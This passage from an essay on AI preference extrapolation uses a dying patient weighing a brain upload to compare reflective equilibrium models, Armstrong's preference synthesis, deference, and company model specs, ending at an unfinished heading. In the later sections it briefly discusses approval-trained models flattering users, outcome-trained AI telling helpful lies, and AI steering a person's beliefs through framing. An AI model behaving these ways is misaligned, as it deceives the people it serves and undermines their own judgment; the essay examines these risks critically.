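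*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* requires that a considered judgment not rest on empirical error. Marta's belief that emulations lose ten years of memories would therefore never enter the process, but her belief about identity would, because no observation has shown it to be false.

One danger is wishful thinking. Marta badly wants to see her daughter grow up, and she could make her views fit together by deciding that the emulation would be her. The AI should probably treat her judgments about who survives as evidence for or against a theory of identity, but not her wish to survive. This distinction is easier to make for Alfred than for Marta. His affection for Doggo is clearly no evidence that Doggo feels anything, but some philosophers think that what people care about partly determines what counts as survival.

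### Rawls on doing ethics without metaphysics

Rawls (1975), in *The Independence of Moral Theory*, argued that philosophers could make progress on much of ethics before settling questions about meaning, knowledge or the mind. He was referring to moral theory, the comparison of whole moral conceptions such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, including how well each fits people's considered judgments. He expected moral philosophers to need a better understanding of these conceptions before they could get far, just as philosophers of language had needed modern logic.

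Rawls used personal identity as one of his test cases. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had suggested that different views of identity "support different moral claims". If a life is a chain of mental connections that weaken over the decades, the boundary between one person and another may seem less deep. That might weaken a common complaint against utilitarianism, that it adds up welfare as if everyone were a single person. Rawls replied that each of the main moral conceptions can use a criterion of identity that fits whatever philosophers of mind conclude, so their conclusions don't favour one conception over another. He also thought that the connections within a life depend partly on society, because people who grow up expecting to answer for their past and plan for their old age will have more unified lives than people who don't. The strength of these connections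 then depends partly on the moral ideas people live by, so it can't be a neutral reason for choosing among those ideas.

Critics have asked whether Rawls's own theory is as neutral as this. He derives his principles of justice from an imagined choice by people who don't know their place in society. *Personal Continuity and Instrumental Rationality in Rawls' Theory of Justice* asks whether this argument assumes that the choosers remain the same people over time. If it does, the article doubts that the imagined choice can justify any principles of justice. If it doesn't, Rawls is right that identity is irrelevant, but his principles need a different justification. A doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility and the self*, agrees with Rawls that he doesn't need to commit to any philosophical theory of the self.

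Even if Rawls is right, his argument gives an AI only limited help. An AI might be able to work out people's views on fairness without first settling what a person is, but Marta is deciding whether to let a clinic destroy her brain, and her answer depends on the theory of identity.

### Account, systematicity and faithfulness

"Costs least to change" is vague, and critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is more a metaphor than a method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a version that a computer can run. It represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences with their negations, together with the logical relations between them. The person's commitments are the sentences they accept. A theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. Three scores, each at most 1, measure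 how good a combination of commitments and theory is. With N for the number of questions on the list, they are:

- Account = 1 − (a/N)². Here a goes up by 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for every sentence the theory implies on which the person has no commitment.
- Systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with a single principle always scores 1.
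- Faithfulness = 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The total is a weighted average of the three, with weights that add up to 1. The process starts with the person's initial commitments. It finds the theory with the best total for those commitments, then the commitments with the best total for that theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops. They call the result a full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments has a higher total and the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else.

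### Marta's views under three weightings

Suppose Marta starts with three judgments: she would survive a teletransporter that rebuilt her from new matter, she would survive if surgeons moved her brain into another body, and an emulation of her would be someone else. The model has no degrees of belief, so her one-in-ten doubt becomes a flat denial. The list also contains a principle she hasn't considered, that a person survives if and only if their mental life continues. If an emulation would continue her mental life, this principle implies her first two judgments and contradicts the third. N is 4, counting the three cases and the principle.

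Marta could adopt the principle and accept that the emulation would be her. Account and systematicity are then both 1, but she has reversed one starting commitment, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)², or about 0.94. She could instead reject the principle and treat her three judgments as three separate principles. Account and faithfulness are then both 1, but systematicity falls to 1 − (2/4)², or 0.75.

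| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Total if she gives up her view of emulations | Total if she keeps it | What the process does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.994 | 0.913 | Gives it up |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.981 | 0.963 | Keeps it |
| 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.975 | 0.988 | Keeps it |

So with the same starting judgments, Marta accepts the scan under the first set of weights and refuses it under the third. With account at 0.55, keeping her view has the higher total only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity.

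In the middle row, the process keeps the view even though giving it up would score higher. When the process chooses its first theory, Marta still denies that the emulation would be her, so the principle fits her commitments badly and scores 0.642, against 0.659 for the three separate judgments. The process then adjusts her commitments to fit those judgments and stops. To reach the better combination, it would have had to change the theory and the commitments together, but it changes only one at a time. People may get stuck in the same way if they test each new idea against everything they currently think.

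Background theories can matter more than the weights. The principle implies that the emulation would be Marta only if emulations have a mental life. Suppose the designer builds in the assumption that computers feel nothing. The principle then implies all three of Marta's judgments, and she keeps her view with a perfect total of 1, whatever the weights. Beisbart and colleagues observe that background theories usually stay fixed during the process. If the designer fixes a theory of consciousness, the designer has settled Marta's view of emulations for her. To avoid this, the designer has to add the theory of consciousness to the list as something she can accept or reject.

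Nobody has shown which weights are right. Beisbart and colleagues mention several possibilities, including one correct set for every topic, different sets for different topics, and leaving the choice to the person. Leaving it to the person would suit preference extrapolation, since some people care much more than others about having a tidy set of principles. But few people could say whether they want systematicity weighted at 0.15 or 0.35, and Marta's life may depend on which weight is used.

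### How many equilibria there are

Different people, or the same person on different days, may also end up in different equilibria. In one example from Beisbart and colleagues, two theories fitted a person's starting commitments equally well, and the process chose between them at random. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the same model to measure how common this is. The simulations covered 26,000 sets of starting commitments on randomly generated topics with seven questions each. About half reached at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those reached only one. But among pairs with different starting commitments on the same topic that each reached a single full equilibrium, only 27% reached the same one.

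Critics say the method lets people justify anything, but Freivogel found this only partly true. On each of 30 topics, the simulations tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments. On a typical topic, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. In the paired simulations, the share of pairs whose commitments were logically compatible rose from 7% to 31%. Yet on every topic, each sentence was part of some full equilibrium and its negation was part of another. If this is also true of real philosophical questions, then for any contested view, careful reflection could lead some people to hold it and others to reject it.

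A typical topic had 16 different end points when most of the weight was on systematicity, and 55 when faithfulness had a weight of 0.44 and systematicity 0.10. Giving more weight to people's starting views therefore preserves more of their disagreements. The sentences in these simulations had no subject matter, so the percentages can't be applied to beliefs about identity. Freivogel expects real topics to have more end points, because a realistic application can involve over a hundred sentences.

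Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, are more pessimistic. In their model, people consider cases one at a time. When their intuition about a case conflicts with their principle, they can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or tolerate a looser fit between the two. Even people who started with the same principles and intuitions could end up with different views because they handled these conflicts differently. The forum comment *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* also raises the possibility that a person might never settle and keep drifting between positions as they revisit old arguments.

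An AI could check for this much as it could with Marta's advisors, by running the process many times with the cases in different orders and, here, with different weights too. If her view of emulations survived nearly every run, the AI would have good reason to keep it. If the view nearly always disappeared, the AI could show her which of her other judgments it conflicts with. If the runs were split, her present beliefs and values would not determine an answer.

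### Armstrong's synthesis of preferences

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda proposes a related algorithm for combining everything a person wants at a given time into one utility function that an AI could follow. Armstrong says the result is not a reflective equilibrium, because he wants to represent the person's preferences as they are, not an ideal version of them. But no single preference is fixed in advance, and a person's views about their own preferences can change the outcome.

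The process starts with partial preferences, which exist inside a person's mental model of a situation and compare two possibilities that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. People have only a few of these in mind at once, so the AI finds the rest with one-step hypothetical questions. These questions can describe imaginary situations, but only briefly, because a long description could create the preference it is supposed to reveal. The AI weights each answer by how strongly the person feels, groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person hasn't considered, and adds them up.

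Meta-preferences, which are preferences about your own preferences, then change the weights. If Marta wishes she were less afraid of hospitals, the AI gives that fear less weight. A weak meta-preference need not override a strong ordinary preference, so a vague wish to be more rational would not cancel Marta's love for her daughter. Armstrong puts meta-preferences in order and lets each affect only those below it. Otherwise "I want my values to be simple", which is itself a simple value, could keep increasing its own weight.

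Armstrong is reluctant to discard any preference completely. He thinks most AI disasters would come from overly simple goals, and that a faint leftover preference does little harm. Under his approach, Marta's reluctance to leave her body could still count at a reduced weight, whereas in the equilibrium model her view of emulations either stays or goes. One commenter objected that a thousand weak preferences are dangerous if even one has a badly defined maximum, and Armstrong agreed that keeping them all is not enough to make the result safe.

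The agenda gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as Armstrong's example of what to do if plants were conscious, because people have no experience of them and ideas that normally go together may no longer do so. Uploading would surely count as extreme. Marta's answer to "Would you rather wake up as an emulation or not wake up?" would therefore get little weight, and her ordinary wishes, such as seeing her daughter graduate, would get more. Armstrong would also slightly penalize an outcome for being extreme and ambiguous. This caution is sensible if the alternative is ordinary life, but Marta's alternative is death within months.

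Deluded wishes are easier to handle. If someone wants to date a person because they wrongly think it would make them happy and respected, the AI keeps the wishes for happiness and respect but steers them away from the date. It rewrites a preference that begins "trees can think, so..." as one that begins "if trees could think...". Armstrong says the result will not reflect a person's factual errors, but if the person is evil, it will reflect that. A contested philosophical view is not clearly a factual error or a value. The AI could turn Marta's refusal into "if the emulation would be someone else, I refuse", but to act on this it would still have to decide whether the condition is true.

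Another commenter raised this problem. They valued positive conscious experiences but didn't know how to extend that preference to every possible physical system, because they couldn't tell which systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that current machine learning could not do this. He thought it should be handled in an earlier stage of the agenda, where the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to. That stage relies on the features that normally go with a concept. Someone who wants "natural" food usually has in mind food that is healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and an AI can extend those ideas to new products. This approach works less well for Doggo, for the same reason that remapping did not settle his case.

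### Poor starting points and coherent prejudice

In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify what people believe. They imagine someone who calmly and confidently judges that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. This person could adjust all their other views to fit this judgment and reach a perfect equilibrium, but the belief would still be unreasonable. If so, reaching equilibrium justifies people's beliefs only if their starting judgments were reasonable.

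In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that critics who demand a strong filter on initial judgments overlook the holistic and social aspects of the method. They would let doubtful judgments in and test them against everything else, including what other people think. This reply is a good one for most people, whose cruel or strange beliefs conflict with many of their other beliefs. It is less convincing for someone whose other beliefs have already adapted to the strange one. Filtering contested philosophical views at the start would also require someone to decide which are unreasonable, and each of the main views has expert defenders.

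Prejudice is the harder problem in practice, because it is common and often coherent. Suppose Alfred's neighbour rents out robot dogs that yelp when people kick them. He believes that only living tissue can feel, that the yelping is just a sound effect, and that people who worry about it are sentimental. These beliefs support one another, and if he gave up the first, he would have to give up the others and his business. He could probably keep that first belief under reflective equilibrium. Armstrong's algorithm wouldn't help either, since Armstrong himself says that it gives a bigoted person a bigoted result.

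Beisbart and colleagues respond that the strength of the related charge of conservatism depends on the weight given to faithfulness. A designer could lower this weight to make prejudices easier to dislodge, but only up to a point. If faithfulness had no weight, any single principle combined with exactly what follows from it would score a perfect 1, whatever the person initially believed. The designer could then learn nothing from the best-scoring state about the person whose preferences the AI was trying to extrapolate.

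Daniels's requirement that background theories have independent support is more useful here. The AI could ask what explains the neighbour's belief, and whether he would still hold it if he earned his living some other way. It could also check whether he applies the same standard elsewhere, for example to a dog with an artificial part in its brain. If the belief turned out to depend on his income, Rawls's conditions would exclude it, because the neighbour has a stake in the answer. But many people who believe that only living tissue can feel have no such stake, and this test gives no reason to exclude their belief.

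## Deferring to people on questions that remain open

Many people believe that only living tissue can feel, or that a digital copy of them would be someone else. Consulting a better informed advisor or searching for consistency may not show whether they are right. A designer can instead defer, which means leaving the question to someone else, usually the people whose preferences are at stake.

Deferring to Marta looks much like keeping her view, because she refuses the scan either way, but the difference matters if she might change her mind. An AI that keeps her view holds it fixed while working out what she would want, whereas one that defers to her asks her and follows her answer, even if she gave a different one last month.

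### Whose judgment

The simplest choice is to defer to Marta as she is now. The AI corrects her mistake about memory loss, asks whether she wants the scan, and does as she says. It doesn't need a theory of identity to do this. Deferring works best when the person who decides is also the one who would be harmed by a wrong decision, as Marta mostly is. But Alfred's neighbour earns money by renting out robot dogs, and if they feel pain, his mistake harms them rather than him.

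Marta could also choose how to reflect before she answers. She might take two weeks to read the best case for each theory of identity and talk to her brother, who would accept the scan. She might refuse to meet any emulations, because she thinks they would sway her. The AI would arrange this and act on her final answer. The designer picked the process that her idealized advisor, Marta+, went through, but here Marta picks the process and goes through it herself. She can stop if she dislikes how it is changing her views, though she learns far less than Marta+ would. The AI might be able to predict her final answer on the first day, but acting on that prediction would mean using an idealized advisor again.

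Marta could also defer to experts, as people do about bridges and medicines, where others can check the results. But philosophers who specialize in personal identity have no comparable record of success, and the PhilPapers survey shows how much philosophers disagree. In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that changing the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Marta can still rely on experts for parts of her question. A neuroscientist can tell her which connections in her brain the scan would record, and a philosopher can point out that her view of emulations fits badly with something else she believes, but neither can tell her with much authority whether she would survive.

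In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed deferring to the AI itself. According to his principle of epistemic deference, a superintelligence would probably be right more often than people on most topics, so people should adopt its opinions wherever they can. He used the principle to argue for specifying an AI's values indirectly, as coherent extrapolated volition does, and letting the AI work out the details. If Marta followed the principle, she would ask the AI which theory of identity is true and believe the answer, so the AI would in effect correct her view with her consent.

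The principle covers most topics, but Marta can't check that identity is one of them. An AI may also be a poor judge of questions about consciousness, because whether computers can feel is partly a question about the AI itself, and its developers influence its answer when they train it.

### A society that takes its time

If Marta's AI gets personal identity wrong, the mistake affects her and her family. If an AI with a built-in theory of identity served a billion people, it could make the same mistake for all of them. Suppose that theory is the psychological view, nearly everyone uploads, and the biological view is true. Then everyone who uploaded has died, but hardly anyone would suspect a mistake, because the emulations remember agreeing to the scan and feel fine.

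The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), have proposed a long reflection to avoid permanent mistakes. Under Ord's plan, humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there. It would then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is best, and put off irreversible steps until it had. Most people would get on with their lives in the meantime. For contested views, this might mean not filling other star systems with emulations until people had a much better idea of whether emulations feel anything.

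Marta has only months to live, so she can't wait for the outcome. A society could still let people like her decide for themselves and postpone only the decisions that would settle the matter for everyone.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing irreversible steps for so long would take a very powerful world government, which could itself be a disaster. MacAskill discusses a related difficulty, which he calls the lock-in paradox. People may have to make some institutions permanent to avoid making their present values permanent.

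A long reflection could also reach an answer for reasons unrelated to the arguments. People who accept uploading could make many copies of themselves, and people who refuse it could not. After a few centuries, most participants might be emulations who believe they survived the scan, and the psychological view would then win any vote whether or not it was true. To prevent this, a society would need rules about copying from the start, and those rules would depend on some view of who counts as a separate person.

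### Autonomy and neutrality

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered when people may override someone else's choice. In his example, a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Mistaking bleach for water is like the first case, but Marta's view of identity is more like the second, because nobody has established that it is false.

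One argument for letting people decide is that they know their own circumstances best, but knowing her own life well does not tell Marta whether identity depends on the body or the mind. Another argument is that people have reason to live by their own judgment even when someone else's is better. If so, there is a reason to defer to Marta however clever the AI becomes, but anyone who rejects this argument will want to defer to her only until the AI is clearly the better philosopher.

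Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that free people who reason carefully will go on holding different religious and philosophical views, because the evidence is complex and people weigh it differently, partly because of their life experience. He thought a state that uses force to impose one of these views treats people who hold the others unfairly. He wanted the state to rely instead on principles that people with different worldviews could each accept for their own reasons. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs would consider fair, not to discover the true morality and build it into machines.

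Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues also want people to agree on standards for AI. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), they reject the aim of matching anyone's preferences, since preferences change with time and context. They argue that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. People who disagree completely about survival might still agree that an assistant should explain what a scan preserves and leave the decision to the patient.

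Courts can sometimes stay neutral in this way. Suppose Marta accepts the scan after all, and a court has to decide who owns her house. If she left it to the emulation in her will, the court can award it the house without deciding whether the emulation is Marta or her heir. But the court must still assume that an emulation can own a house, which someone who thinks that computers feel nothing might dispute. Neutral procedures depend on some agreement about whose interests count, and a dispute about consciousness can be a dispute about that. If the neighbour's robot dogs feel pain, an agreement that is fair to Alfred and the neighbour still leaves out the dogs, who have the most at stake.

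Rawls was also writing about the state, which can force people to comply. Unlike the state, a personal assistant like Marta's could follow a Buddhist's view of the self when advising a Buddhist and a Christian's when advising a Christian, without being unfair to either. An AI running a hospital that serves both would have more reason to be neutral.

### Lasting disagreement or correctable error

The case for neutrality seems stronger if the disagreement is permanent. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should plan as if it is. They think much alignment work depends on an unstated assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel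 lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think AI researchers can likewise do without the assumption of convergence.

Their examples include a dispute about personal identity, in which Christianity teaches that each person has an indivisible soul and Buddhism denies it. Under mistake theory, a term they take from the blogger Scott Alexander, at least one side has made an error that better reasoning would remove. They count CEV, idealized advisors and reflective equilibrium as examples of this approach. They prefer to treat such differences as lasting and to ask how people who disagree can live together, which courts, legislatures and habits of compromise already help people do. They recommend that communities shape the AI systems they use and that many overlapping authorities share control. Alfred's community might then have an AI that treats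 robot dogs as animals, while his neighbour's might have one that treats them as appliances. If someone kicked a robot dog in the street, a court or council would deal with the quarrel.

Leibo and colleagues go further than most defenders of neutrality by largely rejecting the distinction between fact and opinion. They argue that communities have different standards of evidence, such as experiments, scripture or the word of elders, and that these standards are social norms like any others. They also worry that singling out one correct view can become coercive. As evidence, they cite research in which disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think.

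This is a good reason not to design an AI that works only if everyone ends up agreeing. It is weaker evidence that nobody is mistaken, since people can disagree indefinitely about a question that has an answer. Marta needs to know whether the scan would kill her, and finding a way to live alongside people who hold the psychological view wouldn't answer that.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, take nearly the opposite approach. They think many values people actually hold, including widely shared ones, damage the societies that hold them, so an AI that represents everyone's values faithfully would spread the damage. They point out that people say they want accuracy and honesty but reward flattery and agreement when they rate an AI's answers. Kazeev and Phan want developers to follow the stated aspirations. They propose a fixed floor: an AI should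 try to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above that floor, it can adapt to different cultures and to a wide range of reasonable trade-offs between values.

Kazeev and Phan want tests for the floor that don't depend on anyone's approval. Developers can check an AI's accuracy by scoring its forecasts, its competence by seeing whether its advice works, and its honesty by comparing the confidence it expresses with its internal probabilities. None of these tests could show that Marta is wrong about identity, because nothing the emulation did would reveal whether she had survived. So both papers seem to leave this decision to her, although they explain disagreement differently. They would differ more if her whole community shared her belief that emulations lose ten years of memories. Kazeev and Phan would have the AI correct the belief. Leibo and colleagues accept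 that better information can resolve some disagreements, but on their account the AI would first have to ask what the community counts as evidence.

The honesty requirement does limit what an AI may tell Marta. Kazeev and Phan note that an AI judged only by outcomes would learn to tell helpful lies, because patients who are overconfident about a treatment are more likely to stick to it. They rule out such lies, however much good the lies would do. If the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the emulation would be Marta, it can't calm her by saying she will wake up in a new body.

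Kazeev and Phan also object to letting stakeholders negotiate the standards, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, because people with harmful values could reach a harmful agreement. They think the dependence test (asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false) is better than collecting ratings, but that people's existing opinions can distort the answers.

### A rule against making errors worse

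A more limited rule would let people keep their opinions but stop the AI from misleading them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the fact that AI systems change what people want as well as serving it. They propose several limits on how a system may do this, and one of them, epistemic integrity, concerns the beliefs on which a person's preferences depend. For each such belief b, the expected error after the next exchange must be no greater than the error now:

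E[error(b at time t + 1)] ≤ error(b at time t)

At a minimum, then, the system should not make factual errors worse, and it may help reduce them where reliable evidence is available. Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that students' preferences about education depended partly on mistaken folk theories and changed when someone corrected those theories. They limit the rule to factual errors and exclude moral disagreement. They also advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce, because judgments about what counts as an error can be wrong too.

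One measure of error they suggest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a person gives a claim and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Suppose Marta is 80% sure that emulations lose ten years of memories. They don't, so her error is 0.8², or 0.64. If the AI shows her the clinic's records and her confidence falls to 30%, her error falls to 0.09, so the rule allows the conversation. Her belief that the emulation would be her is harder to score.

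| Marta's probability that the emulation would be her | Error if it would be her | Error if it would be someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, her present view | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A conversation that moves Marta from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces her error if the emulation would be her and increases it if not. The AI could weight the two columns by its own probability that the emulation would be Marta. It would then calculate that the conversation reduces her error if that probability is above 0.3 and increases it if the probability is below 0.3. If it used the rule this way, the AI would be relying on its own opinion about identity instead of deferring to Marta's. Kanwal and Tran's call for caution suggests that the AI should not use the rule for such questions at all. The AI would then correct Marta about the memories and leave her view of identity alone.

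Their formula is also stricter than their summary of it. It applies to every belief at every step, so it seems to rule out a lesson that leaves someone more confused at first but better informed by the end. Philosophical arguments often have this effect. Someone who thinks carefully about teletransporters for the first time may hold a worse theory of identity midway through the discussion than before it.

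### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave, and both give considerable weight to people's own judgment. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge or civil servant who serves people with very different politics. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. If asked for its view, it can decline to give it while admitting that it has one. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly, even if people dislike the answer.

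Marta's question about memory loss is on the clear side of that line, and her question about identity is on the ambiguous side. Anthropic also gives a reason that applies especially to AI. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The constitution leaves open what ethics ultimately is, and Anthropic hopes to help civilization approach such questions wisely without making irreversible bets. This resembles the reasoning behind the long reflection.

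OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Human agency is one of the revised document's five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

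In the new passages on preference extrapolation that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that a model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. The model may raise these points, for instance by noting that the user could regret an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs.

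On this approach, extrapolation guides what the AI tells people, but people still make the decisions. Fred's AI would tell him that the diamond is in box B and wait for him to ask for that box. If Marta's AI predicted that two weeks of reading would change her mind, it could suggest the reading but could not book the scan. OpenAI applies the same restriction to what a future society should choose, which seems to rule out an AI that carries out humanity's extrapolated wishes without asking.

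OpenAI also doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society. It writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that this would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Training a model to correct contested philosophical views would put the company in a similar position on metaphysics.

Mowshowitz summarizes OpenAI's position as telling people when they are being foolish and then letting them be foolish. His main new criticism is that many of the examples added to the document have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case in this sense. The user will probably know by tomorrow whether they would have regretted sending it, while Marta will never find out whether she was right.

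### Silence and deadlines

An AI that declines to take sides can still influence the outcome. Suppose a child asks whether it's okay to kick a neighbour's robot dog, and the AI replies only that experts disagree. The child may well take that as permission. OpenAI wrote of an earlier version of its Model Spec that models should give thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. The February 2025 version listed refusing to engage with controversial topics among the ways a model can steer people. Without relying on any one theory of consciousness, the AI could tell the child that the dog might be able to feel pain, so kicking it risks hurting it.

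Balanced answers also involve choices. An AI that explains identity to Marta has to decide whether to include the less popular further-fact view and which theory to describe first. If she says, "I've read all that, just tell me what you think", an AI that refuses in order to protect her independence is withholding something she has asked for. Telling her its opinion, its reasons and how unsure it is would probably respect her more. But if it did this for millions of patients, it would have the kind of influence that worries Anthropic.

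Some decisions can't wait for the person to reflect. Suppose Marta has a stroke, and the clinic can scan her brain only within the next hour. The AI can't ask her. It can follow her last refusal, but then deferring to her is the same as keeping her view. It can ask her brother, but he holds the psychological view and would say yes. Or it can predict what she would have said after the reflection she planned, but OpenAI's rule seems to forbid that. The rule works well when a person can answer, but it helps less when they can't, because every remaining option relies on somebody's guess.

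Waiting is risky for a whole society too. If the psychological view is true and covers emulations, everyone who dies during a long reflection that bans uploading could have survived by uploading. If it is false, the ban saves everyone who would otherwise have died by uploading. A government that postpones its decision in order to avoid a permanent mistake still accepts one of these risks.

### Reflecting with a persuasive AI

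Deferring to people's reflection makes less sense if the AI can decide what they conclude. Marta would probably do much of her thinking in conversation with an AI, and the way it presents her options could affect what she decides. Kanwal and Tran review earlier experiments on this kind of influence. In one classic example, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when researchers described its results as survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were the same. In an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, changing what an algorithm showed people slightly shifted the emotions they expressed, without anyone trying to persuade them.

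The first experiment has a close parallel in Marta's case, although neither experiment involved a chatbot or a belief about identity. An AI could tell her that the scan would preserve nearly all her memories, or that it would destroy her brain. Both statements are true, and her answer may depend on which one the AI emphasizes. An AI could also influence her by agreeing with her. Kazeev and Phan cite evidence that models trained for approval learn to agree with users even when they need correcting. Two weeks of conversation with such a model might only make Marta surer of what she already thought.

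If Marta did change her mind, she may have been persuaded by good reasons that were new to her rather than manipulated by the AI. But a skilled persuader can also make weak reasons sound good, and she would have trouble telling the difference. It is hard to say how easily people would change their beliefs about identity. Most have thought little about the subject, which might make them easier to persuade, but they may also feel strongly that a copy would be someone else.

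Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how much an AI can influence a person's preferences. A designer would compare how the preferences develop with the AI with how they would have developed under some baseline, such as no intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The designer would then cap both the total difference and how much of it can arise in a single step. This would restrain an honest AI with a very good argument as well as a manipulative one, because the cap applies to how far Marta's preferences move, regardless of why.

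A designer could give Marta someone to argue the other side. Her brother could argue for uploading and a friend against it, but they might not do much to offset a very persuasive AI that favoured one answer. Two equally skilled AIs could argue for opposite theories instead. She would hear the strongest case for each, but which one convinced her might still depend on which she heard last.

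## Personal identity, uploading and dementia

Everyone who has advised Marta has assumed that she needs to know whether the emulation would be her. Derek Parfit thought this question matters far less than people think. If he was right, her AI might be able to advise her without answering it.

### Parfit's argument from division

People have survived strokes and injuries that left them with the use of only half their brain. Parfit imagines that either half of his own brain could support his whole mental life, and that surgeons destroy one half and transplant the other into a body just like his. Anyone who thinks that a person whose whole brain is transplanted survives in the new body should say that Parfit survives too.

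Parfit then imagines that the surgeons save both halves of his brain and put each into a different body. Two people wake up with his memories, character and plans. They can't both be Parfit, since they are two people and he was one, and neither has a better claim to be him than the other. So it seems that neither is Parfit and he has ceased to exist. But his relation to each of them is the same as his relation to the single survivor in the earlier case. If that relation gave him everything worth having in survival when one transplant worked, it is hard to see how he could lose all of it because both worked.

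Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters in survival. Most of what matters is Relation R, his term for psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity means overlapping chains of such links. He compares identity to having a twin. In an imaginary community, all children are born as twins, and those who lose their twin suffer psychological damage, so parents believe that every child needs a twin. When some parents have triplets, none of the three has a twin, but none is worse off.

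A copying error would be enough to divide an emulated person. Suppose Marta accepts the scan, the clinic starts her emulation, and a technician accidentally starts the same file on a second server. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains that psychological theories of identity need a "no branching" clause to avoid saying that two people are one. Under that clause, the technician may have ended Marta's existence without affecting the first emulation. It is hard to believe this would be as bad for her as death. Some philosophers resist Parfit's conclusion by counting people differently. David Lewis held that two people were there all along, sharing a body until the division, so each survives.

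### Self-concern and distribution between people

If identity doesn't matter, either something else gives people a reason for special concern about their own futures, or nothing does. Parfit thought both positions were defensible. On what he called the Extreme Claim, only a deep further fact, such as a soul, could justify this concern, and no such fact exists. On the Moderate Claim, Relation R justifies it. Marta would therefore have reason to accept the scan on the Moderate Claim, as long as the emulation had experiences, but on the Extreme Claim she would have no special reason to care what happened to the emulation or to her own body.

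Connectedness comes in degrees, so on the Moderate Claim someone may reasonably care less about themselves at eighty than about themselves tomorrow. This seems to excuse a young man who ruins his health for fun. Parfit answered by treating the man's older self somewhat like another person, whom the young man may not harm without the older self's consent, so that great imprudence would be immoral rather than irrational.

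Parfit also thought that views about identity should affect how we distribute benefits and burdens. Most people think pain now can be worth accepting for a larger benefit later in the same life, but that hurting one person to benefit another is harder to justify. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that someone who gives up belief in a further fact might apply principles of fair distribution within lives as well as between them. Imposing a hard childhood for the sake of a comfortable old age would then need more justification. But the same person might also give those principles less weight everywhere, because lives would seem less separate. This is the argument that Rawls rejected.

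### Johnston's reply

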